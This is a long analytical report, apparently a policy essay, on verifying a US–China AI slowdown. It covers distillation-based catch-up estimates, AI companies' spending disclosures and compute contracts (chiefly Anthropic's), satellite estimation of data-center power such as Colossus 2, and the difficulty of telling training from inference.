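Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. The September reactions suggest that a pause would be more convincing without new chip restrictions. But his plan keeps the option of slowing China down if negotiations fail, and Beijing would know that. Lifting some chip controls during an American slowdown would be a strong signal, because Chinese companies could confirm the change by buying the chips. Lifting them would also give up much of the lead that Amodei wants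 to protect, so no American government is likely to do it soon.

Technical verification might avoid some of these problems by letting each government check a specific claim without trusting the other. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, proposes this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Li is suspicious of this as well. He warned that if a joint slowdown depended on model testing and chip monitoring, American industry standards could become international rules that limit how fast China catches up.

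### How far behind Chinese laboratories are

The value of a slowdown as a signal depends on how much of its lead the side slowing down risks. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, analyzed how a slowdown by American laboratories would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work.

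The smaller number comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that found an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The ChinaTalk author would add about two months, because American laboratories often hold back their best models for a while and Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Hu cited a gap of three to six months.

The larger number depends on computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past trends, that advantage should give the US a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and the ChinaTalk author thinks distillation is only part of the explanation.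 A laboratory that trails by a few months can also buy training data and RL environments after their prices have fallen, copy proven methods, and use hiring or theft to get what it can't copy.

American laboratories are trying to make it harder for Chinese laboratories to follow them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data as a result. But users can still see a coding agent's actions, so a Chinese laboratory can train on them and test the resulting code itself. In September American companies were still disclosing large distillation campaigns, including one by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

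The ChinaTalk author concluded that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. How much would remain depends on whether following recovers a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the lead. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their lead before any following would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. The remaining gap would be 3.25 months if following always recovers 6.5 months, and about 4.9 months if it always recovers half the lead.

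A three-quarters cut would be riskier. The lead before following would be 6.5 months, and the gap would be either 3.25 months or zero, depending on which assumption is right. China's chip supply might also grow in the meantime. The argument that the United States could slow down without an agreement is therefore much safer for a moderate slowdown than for a severe one.

### What a follower notices

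A Chinese laboratory that learns from American releases would notice a late release sooner than a late training run, because its engineers are waiting to study and distill the new model. Anthropic's decision to move pretraining from November to January had no immediate effect on such a laboratory, since the company's existing models were still on sale. Any effect would come months later and look much like slow testing.

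Chinese laboratories notice a delayed release sooner than any other delay, but it slows American development the least. It may even widen the real gap, as the ChinaTalk author points out, because the American laboratory can use its unreleased model while its Chinese rivals have nothing new to follow. The table below illustrates this with a simplified calculation. It assumes that a Chinese laboratory can match an American model either by following it, seven months after its release, or by working alone, 13.5 months after the American laboratory first had it, whichever comes sooner.

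| Time the American laboratory holds the model | Gap counted from release | Gap counted from first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 5.5 months | 13.5 months |

In the last row, the Chinese laboratory has stopped waiting and reached the same level alone. Anyone counting from release dates would think China was catching up, although it had fallen further behind. American politicians might therefore demand an end to the delay. Chinese officials who understood the last column might decide that a release delay has the same effect as a chip ban, whatever the company's motive for ordering it.

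If Chinese laboratories depend on American releases as much as these estimates suggest, an American slowdown would also slow them down without any decision by Beijing. An American observer might then see fewer new models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and wrongly conclude that China was matching the restraint. The error could last until American laboratories sped up again and Chinese laboratories followed. Chip orders would help distinguish deliberate restraint from dependence, since a laboratory with no new American models to follow would still have reason to buy more chips.

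## Spending plans and chip purchases as evidence

An AI company has to order chips and rent data centers long before it can train a model on them. If it sells shares to the public, it must tell investors much of what it has bought and promised to buy, and rivals can read these disclosures. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, which develop frontier models, publish such figures. So do Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. Anthropic's figures became public with its prospectus in October 2026. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so outsiders can't read its accounts.

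### What companies tell investors

Listed American companies publish accounts every quarter, and an outside auditor checks the annual ones. The accounts show how much a company has spent on data centers and chips. Companies must also describe large future commitments, including major leases they have signed that have not yet begun. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's figures for the end of September, which show $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not started and similar obligations.

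Guidance is a company's forecast of its spending for the current or coming year. No US rule requires it, but large technology companies usually give it on their quarterly calls with investors.

Capital expenditure can miss a developer that rents its chips. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, the chip purchase appears in Amazon's capital expenditure, while Anthropic reports a running cost and a commitment to keep paying. A rival therefore has to read both companies' documents, and the supplier's may not reveal much. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) found that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, were hidden inside much bigger totals in the suppliers' filings. Anthropic's smaller agreement with SpaceX was easier to find because SpaceX's prospectus listed it at $1.25 billion a month.

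Companies also list risk factors. Anthropic gave investors 88, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A rival can learn very little from most of these warnings. For example, Anthropic warned that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", which is true of every developer. Anthropic's disclosure that it had delayed a pretraining run is more informative, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened.

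### Why misleading investors is risky

Falsifying Anthropic's prospectus would have been risky because investors could sue without proving an intent to deceive. Once a company's shares are trading, investors can also sue over other public statements, including blog posts, but they must usually show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Amodei published his November essay after Anthropic's listing, so a deliberate lie in it would have been riskier than one in his September essay, which he published while the company was still private.

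A prospectus or annual report is still harder to fake than an essay, because executives sign it, lawyers and accountants review it, and its figures can later prove wrong.

A company's spending forecasts have less legal weight than its reported spending, because US law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Microsoft (2026) gave such a warning on its July call with investors, saying that actual results could differ materially from its predictions. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had to be more careful with forecasts in its prospectus than Microsoft did on its call.

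No regulator confirms that the figures are true. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy. The commission's staff do read drafts and ask questions, and companies often revise their disclosures in response. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of October 26. It filled in the table on November 2. Each public version is dated, so outsiders can compare versions and see which commitments changed.

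### Microsoft's cancelled leases

In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two private operators for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-center capacity in the United States. Microsoft had not announced the cancellations, and the analysts learned of them from contacts in the data-center business. In March they reported that over the previous six months Microsoft had dropped projects in the United States and Europe with about two gigawatts of capacity, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of it.

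TD Cowen first suggested that Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed. Some investors were ready to believe this because DeepSeek's low-cost R1 model, released a month earlier, had made them wonder whether AI would need fewer data centers than planned. If so, the cancellations might be the start of a general slowdown in AI spending.

The analysts' other explanation was a change in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. In January OpenAI had announced Stargate, a data-center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, and Microsoft had stopped being its exclusive supplier of computing power. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work.

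Microsoft did not deny the cancellations. It said it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing in all regions, and it still planned to spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. In April it confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a billion-dollar plan in Ohio.

Microsoft's later spending did not fit a general slowdown. It spent about $88 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2025, then $34.9 billion in the next quarter, when it had forecast $30 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company, quoted its finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year that began in July 2025 and to nearly double its data center space over two years. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), investors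 were by then nervous about how much it was spending.

TD Cowen observed the cancellations correctly, but its first interpretation held up for only about eight months. The OpenAI explanation has lasted better, and it shows why a supplier's spending is weak evidence about a developer's pace. A rival that concluded from the cancelled leases that OpenAI was slowing down would have been wrong, because OpenAI was arranging to get its computing power from other companies.

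### What the largest companies planned in 2026

The four largest spenders together spent more than $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's calculation. The table gives the forecasts they made at three points in the year for their 2026 spending, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October | Spent, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
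| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of that year. Meta told investors it plans to bet even more aggressively on AI, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-center companies will spend up to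 $1.16 trillion.

Companies often give next year's spending guidance only in words, and others may turn the words into numbers. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), from Taiwan, reported that Alphabet expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. But it quotes Alphabet's finance chief predicting only a significant increase and promising details with the next quarter's results.

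Microsoft was the only one of the four to cut its forecast. Hood said that outside companies renting chips to Microsoft had delivered some of them late. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, rose 48% in the same quarter. Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that the company expected faster growth in the next quarter. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to explain the cut.

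Even the period the forecast covered was unclear. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* gives the $170 billion for 2026, while UDN gives it for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Mint's version fits Hood's explanation better, because she expected the late chips to arrive between January and June, which would lower spending in calendar 2026 but not in the fiscal year.

### Anthropic's commitments

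Anthropic's contracts are more direct evidence of a frontier developer's plans than its suppliers' capital spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts and the terms on which Anthropic can leave them. The table shows the largest of those with a stated amount. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also builds its own frontier models.

| Supplier | Amount in the October 26 filing | Lasts until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
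|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
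| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |

Tom's Hardware totaled all the deals, including some not shown here, at $782 billion to $807 billion. Mowshowitz reached roughly $800 billion. These sums mix guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Anthropic's own total, first published on November 2, was $895.4 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed amounts. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

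Comparing totals from different sources can easily suggest a surge that did not happen. On September 29 Reuters, working from a confidential draft of the prospectus, put Anthropic's planned spending over ten years at $518 billion or more. Compared with that figure, $900.9 billion looks like a 74% rise in six weeks. But the later figure includes payments as late as 2045, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that estimates from different filings are not interchangeable. Following one contract through successive filings is safer.

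AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments belongs to arrangements that one side can already end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If Anthropic slowed its research, it would still owe the remaining $680 billion or so over the life of its contracts, though possibly less if suppliers failed to deliver.

### What moved when training paused

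OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their RL training in the summer of 2026, and in the autumn Anthropic postponed a pretraining run. No published forecast or commitment fell in a way that matched either company's pause.

Anthropic spent more on compute during the quarter that included its RL pause. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the company's operating loss for July to September mainly to extra computing power it bought at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it buys such capacity, which usually costs more, when demand exceeds what it has already ordered. The pause apparently did not free enough chips to avoid these purchases.

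Anthropic also kept signing long contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, its minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. By late October it had signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, this time including leases. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown during those months.

On October 26, Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its pretraining run. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compared that day's filing with the one from November 10 and found that Anthropic's minimum commitments had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion for Google and from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion for Microsoft. Together, the minimums rose by $9.1 billion in about two weeks.

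The Lambda contract is the best evidence on whether Anthropic was planning a long halt, because Anthropic had a chance to back out. Lambda had failed to secure a building lease in time, so either side could cancel $34.9 billion of the deal. Anthropic told investors that it did not currently intend to cancel. A company that expected to need much less compute in later years would have had good reason to cancel, or at least to keep quiet about its intentions.

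None of the large companies cut their spending forecasts in response to the pauses either. Between July and October, Amazon and Alphabet left their 2026 forecasts unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft lowered its forecast, citing late deliveries.

These figures do not show that the pauses were false. Anthropic would have kept its contracts with Google and Lambda whether it had delayed the run for six weeks, as it said, or secretly started it in November. Because the evidence is about equally likely in both cases, it should hardly change a rival's opinion about the delay.

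### Why spending cannot show a short slowdown

Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The chips that arrived in November 2026 mostly reflected decisions it made in 2025 or early 2026, before any of the 2026 pauses. If it decided in October to train less, the effect on its orders would show up in late 2027 at the earliest, long after a six-week delay had ended.

A delay would not reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers, and it would leave few, if any, of the company's chips idle. Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

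The delivery schedule also casts doubt on how much Anthropic sacrificed. Its contract minimum with Microsoft starts in November 2026, and it expects SpaceXAI to deliver the last of its capacity in December. A run that starts in January could have more chips available than one that started in November. Anthropic has not said which chips the run will use, so the timing may be a coincidence. Even so, a rival should not assume that starting the run six weeks late will delay its completion by as much.

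Total spending also doesn't show how a company divides its chips between research and customers. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. A large enough pause might change those shares.

Suppose the postponed run would have used 15% of Anthropic's compute. A six-week delay, a little under half a quarter, would free about 7% of the quarter's compute. The research share would fall from 66% to 59% if all of that went to customers, and would not change if it all went to smaller experiments. Even a seven-point fall would be hard to interpret, because the share for paying customers had already moved by about 17 points in a year, from at most 44% to at most 27%, without any announced slowdown.

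Long contracts do make a long halt less likely. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers. If it stopped improving its models for a year, it could lose customers to rivals and still owe its suppliers.

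Anthropic could afford a short halt more easily. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it expected its share sales in November to bring in another $84.6 billion. Together these would cover about three years of payments at $70.7 billion a year, not counting its other costs. Rivals can infer that Anthropic intends to keep building frontier models for years, but its finances would not force it to start the next run in January.

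### What a credible cut would look like

A company that wanted to slow down for more than a year could lower its spending forecast. The four largest spenders all expect to increase their spending, so a company that cut its forecast might still spend more than the year before. If the four spent about $730 billion in 2027, the same as in 2026, their total would be $270 billion below the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects. A rival should compare new guidance with both earlier plans and the previous year's spending.

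A company might also cut its spending forecast because customers want less. If so, its cloud sales should slow, and it should be offering spare chips at lower prices. A company that is restraining itself should still have more customers than it can serve. In October 2026, a cut would have been hard to blame on weak cloud demand, since Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year and Azure's had risen 48%. But the businesses that pay for the data centers were weaker. Alphabet's advertising sales from search and other channels grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, according to The Business Times.

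Investor pressure is harder to rule out as the reason for a spending cut. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in from July to September, and its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value the day after it reported this. If Alphabet lowered its forecast for 2027, many shareholders would be relieved. The company could please them and still call the cut a safety measure, so the announcement would be weak evidence that safety was the reason.

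Spending delayed by late deliveries recovers after a few months, which distinguishes it from a slowdown. Hood said that Microsoft would spend the postponed money in the first half of 2027, and outsiders can check its accounts for that period. Microsoft was also putting more of its capex into equipment it could use soon, with about 75% going to short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. A company preparing for a long slowdown would have little reason to buy chips faster than buildings, because chips lose their value sooner.

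The most believable cut would cost the company money it could not recover. It might pay a penalty to end a contract and report the loss in its accounts, where an auditor would check it. The supplier might then report a lost order of about the same size. Anthropic could do something similar in early 2027, when it can end the SpaceXAI arrangements with 90 days' notice. The arrangements cost about $3.1 billion a month, so ending them would remove about $37 billion a year of computing power. SpaceX is publicly traded and would probably have to tell investors, giving rivals a second source.

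But SpaceXAI could then use the returned chips to train its own models. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it competes for compute with some of the world's largest companies. A company that gives up capacity in a tight market makes a real sacrifice, but total frontier development may hardly slow.

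A promise about research spending would be more useful than a cut in total capex. Companies already report research costs separately from the cost of serving customers. Anthropic could forecast how much it will spend on compute for research in the coming year, and investors could later compare the forecast with its accounts. Such a promise would let Anthropic keep serving customers while it slowed research. But it would have to define the line between research and serving customers carefully, because a model that answers customers can also write code for its successor.

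### Chip sales and the Chinese record

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its data-center sales every quarter. A large fall might show that many developers were ordering less at the same time. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to cloud companies and server makers, so its accounts do not show which developer will use them or for what. They also leave out chips that other companies design. The largest part of Anthropic's commitments is for Google's chips, called TPUs, and it also uses chips from Amazon and AMD. A developer could cause Nvidia's sales to fall by switching to Google's chips, without slowing down.

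Chip purchases can also fall for reasons unrelated to buyers' plans. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer expect to sell.

Chinese companies disclose less about their spending. ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, is private and does not publish full accounts. DeepSeek is also private, and outsiders have learned about its plans mostly from leaks. Alibaba and Tencent are listed and report their capital spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, and it later said it would spend more. Alphabet spent almost as much as that original pledge in the single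 quarter to September 2026.

A cut in a Chinese company's capital spending may reveal little about whether it is choosing to slow AI development. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than it had forecast, and it attributed the change to the supply of AI chips. An American rival had no reason to read this as a deliberate slowdown, but Tencent's accounts would have looked much the same if it had been holding back for safety reasons.

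Chip orders would still help to show whether a Chinese laboratory was slowing by choice or only waiting for new American models to follow, but outsiders can see only part of the computing power these companies use. US rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop them from using such chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad adds to the provider's capital spending and may report no chip purchases of its own. If its spending at home falls, it may have slowed down or moved the work abroad.

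## Data centers seen by satellite

A company's accounts show how much it spends on computing power, but not where its chips are or when they start running. Satellite images can help show both. A developer can't easily hide a building that covers many football fields and has rows of cooling fans outside, though it can keep its training schedule secret. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the size of the largest AI data centers and explains its methods.

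### From images to megawatts and chips

Researchers first have to find the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media among its sources of leads. For example, the New York Times alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

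A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, so the researchers look for three features together. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators form rows of boxes beside the building. A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In the sharpest commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, researchers can count the fans on each cooling unit.

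The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the site needs enough equipment to remove it. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model's estimate of cooling capacity was 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document.

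Permits can also reveal what a company plans to build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some applications include blueprints. Utilities and grid operators sometimes disclose large requests for electricity. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI's first data center in the city, Colossus 1, was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW.

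The last step converts megawatts into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other hardware)

When the researchers don't know which chips a data center contains, they infer the type from what its owner had acquired about three months earlier. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second.

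### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built Colossus 2 in Memphis, next to a power plant across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates each stage of construction.

| Date | What the images showed | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing next to an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | Batteries in place and gas turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
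| January 13, 2026 | A new array of large cooling fans, almost complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | The first array running and a second half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, and a third building half roofed | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The megawatt figures equal those SpaceX gave in its prospectus plus 14% for other computing equipment, so the 210 MW listed for the first cluster becomes 239 MW. The images helped Epoch AI date each stage and check that the equipment could support that many chips. In June the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, both a little below the estimate but well within the method's margin of error.

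Someone who relied only on the Memphis utility's records could have badly underestimated the site's power use. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supply the data center over dedicated lines. The order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that supplies gas turbines, was another clue. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculated in 2025 that xAI accounted for about 1,140 MW of it.

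These checks can quickly expose a false claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1,000 MW, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite imagery showed only 350 MW of cooling at the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data center in Ajman were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame was still only nearing completion in August.

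Musk and Khazna exaggerated their progress, whereas a developer that wanted to look restrained would have to understate it. If it announced a halt to construction but kept building, the same images would show new roofs and fans. Outsiders have already enforced a limit in roughly this way. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

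Images can also show a real construction pause, but not how long it will last. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, a month before analysts reported that it had cancelled leases elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will be the largest site it tracks, with 2,263 MW in 2028. At the time, a rival might have taken the pause and the cancelled leases as the start of a long retreat.

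### Accuracy and coverage

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 946 MW estimate, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. Errors can be larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Fairwater building that was far too small to use that much power, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet have no obvious fans outside.

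A revised estimate can also be mistaken for sudden growth. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW within a few days. The new figure may include a construction phase that finished earlier, so a rival should not assume that 300 MW was built in those few days.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database had covered 44% in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so in more than two months of adding sites, its capacity grew only slightly faster than the world total. Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centers of less than 100 MW, which are harder to find.

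The method works in China, though estimates of the chips are less certain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing capacity Colossus 2 had in the summer. The researchers judged that buildings were running when they saw colored blurs from spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers, or cars parked outside. A local government announcement about a completed building helped them estimate when the next one would open.

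The researchers have less evidence for identifying the chips. On November 6 they cut their estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, while their estimate of its power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. They had revised their assumptions about the mix of chips inside, with other Huawei models and Nvidia's H20 taking the place of most of the Ascend 910Cs. The revision supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 objection that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the hardware indoors, but considers them useful for tracking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

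Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. Epoch AI lists two large data centers in Malaysia, but images of those buildings would not show whose models run inside.

### A frontier training run in 17 days

The largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025 was about 5×10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Colossus 2 could match it in less than three weeks, under these assumptions:

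- The site has 946 MW of IT power and uses all of it for one run.
- Each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment.
- Each chip performs 5×10^14 useful operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's peak rate in the 8-bit format that most frontier training uses.

At 1.4 kW per chip, 946 MW can power about 676,000 chips, which together perform 3.4×10^20 operations a second. At that rate, 5×10^26 operations take about 17 days.

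The run would take 12 days if the true IT power is 1.4 times higher, and 24 days if it is 1.4 times lower. Colossus 2 also has newer chips that do more work per watt, so the run would take about 10 days if calculated from its estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents instead of its power.

The first assumption is the least realistic. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding-tool maker Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, so one developer probably can't use the whole site. With a third of it, the run would take 51 days. Frontier runs have also grown since Grok 4, and a run ten times as large would take 171 days on the whole site.

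Even a 51-day run could begin and end between two of the dated images, since the gaps between the last four dates in the construction table are 70 to 86 days. More frequent images would not help much, because the building has the same roof, turbines and fans whether or not a run is under way. A developer can also stop a run and move it to another site without any construction at either one.

Anthropic's delayed pretraining run could start at Colossus 2, at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, or somewhere else, in November or in January. Satellite images would show that Anthropic had access to enough chips for the run by November, but not whether it used them.

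### Telling training from inference

A developer that slowed its training could use the same chips to serve customers. Outsiders would need to distinguish training from inference, and a building's design isn't enough to tell them apart. TechNode (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data center in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for inference, and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. If DeepSeek later did train on them, the site would look the same from above.

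Training and inference use electricity differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, and they may all wait while the system saves its progress, so the site's power draw can rise and fall sharply. Inference serves many separate requests, so its power draw tends to be steadier from second to second but to rise and fall with the working day. Heat shows these patterns less clearly because water and metal warm up and cool down slowly.

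Network traffic is more distinctive, because chips that train one model together exchange far more data than groups of chips answering separate requests. But when the training takes place in a single data center, almost all of that traffic stays inside the building.

| Observer | What it could measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Power of each chip, traffic between servers and records of jobs | Little, but rivals would have to trust its account |
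| Cloud provider renting out the chips | Power and network use of each customer's servers | The purpose of a job, unless the customer reveals it |
| Electricity utility | Total draw from the grid | Power from on-site turbines, and each tenant's share |
| Internet provider | Volume of data entering and leaving | Traffic inside the site |
| Foreign state | Heat from buildings and cooling equipment, and whatever its spies obtain | Brief changes in power, and what the chips compute |

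The best evidence of a slowdown is the hardest for rivals to get. A cloud provider could probably tell a large training run from ordinary customer traffic, but it has promised its customers confidentiality and may compete with them. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic and builds its own frontier models, so it may know more about Anthropic's training than other laboratories do.

A utility's records may not reveal that a developer has stopped a training job. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If a site running at 80% stopped a training job that accounted for a quarter of its load, its power use would fall only to 60%, still within the normal range, even if the idle chips used no electricity. If the developer gave the chips other work, the total might not change.

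Developers could also disguise the pattern, for example by running other jobs during pauses in training to smooth out the load. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that identifying what chips are doing from their power consumption is likely to be difficult if a well-resourced state tries to deceive the observer. They thought it could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then learn how much power known jobs use over time. That requires the developer's cooperation, which a distant observer doesn't have.

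Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before the developer can reward the good ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cluster doing RL may look partly like one that serves customers. OpenAI's August pause affected this kind of training. Someone with a perfect record of the site's electricity use might not have known whether the chips were training Astra's successor or answering users' questions.

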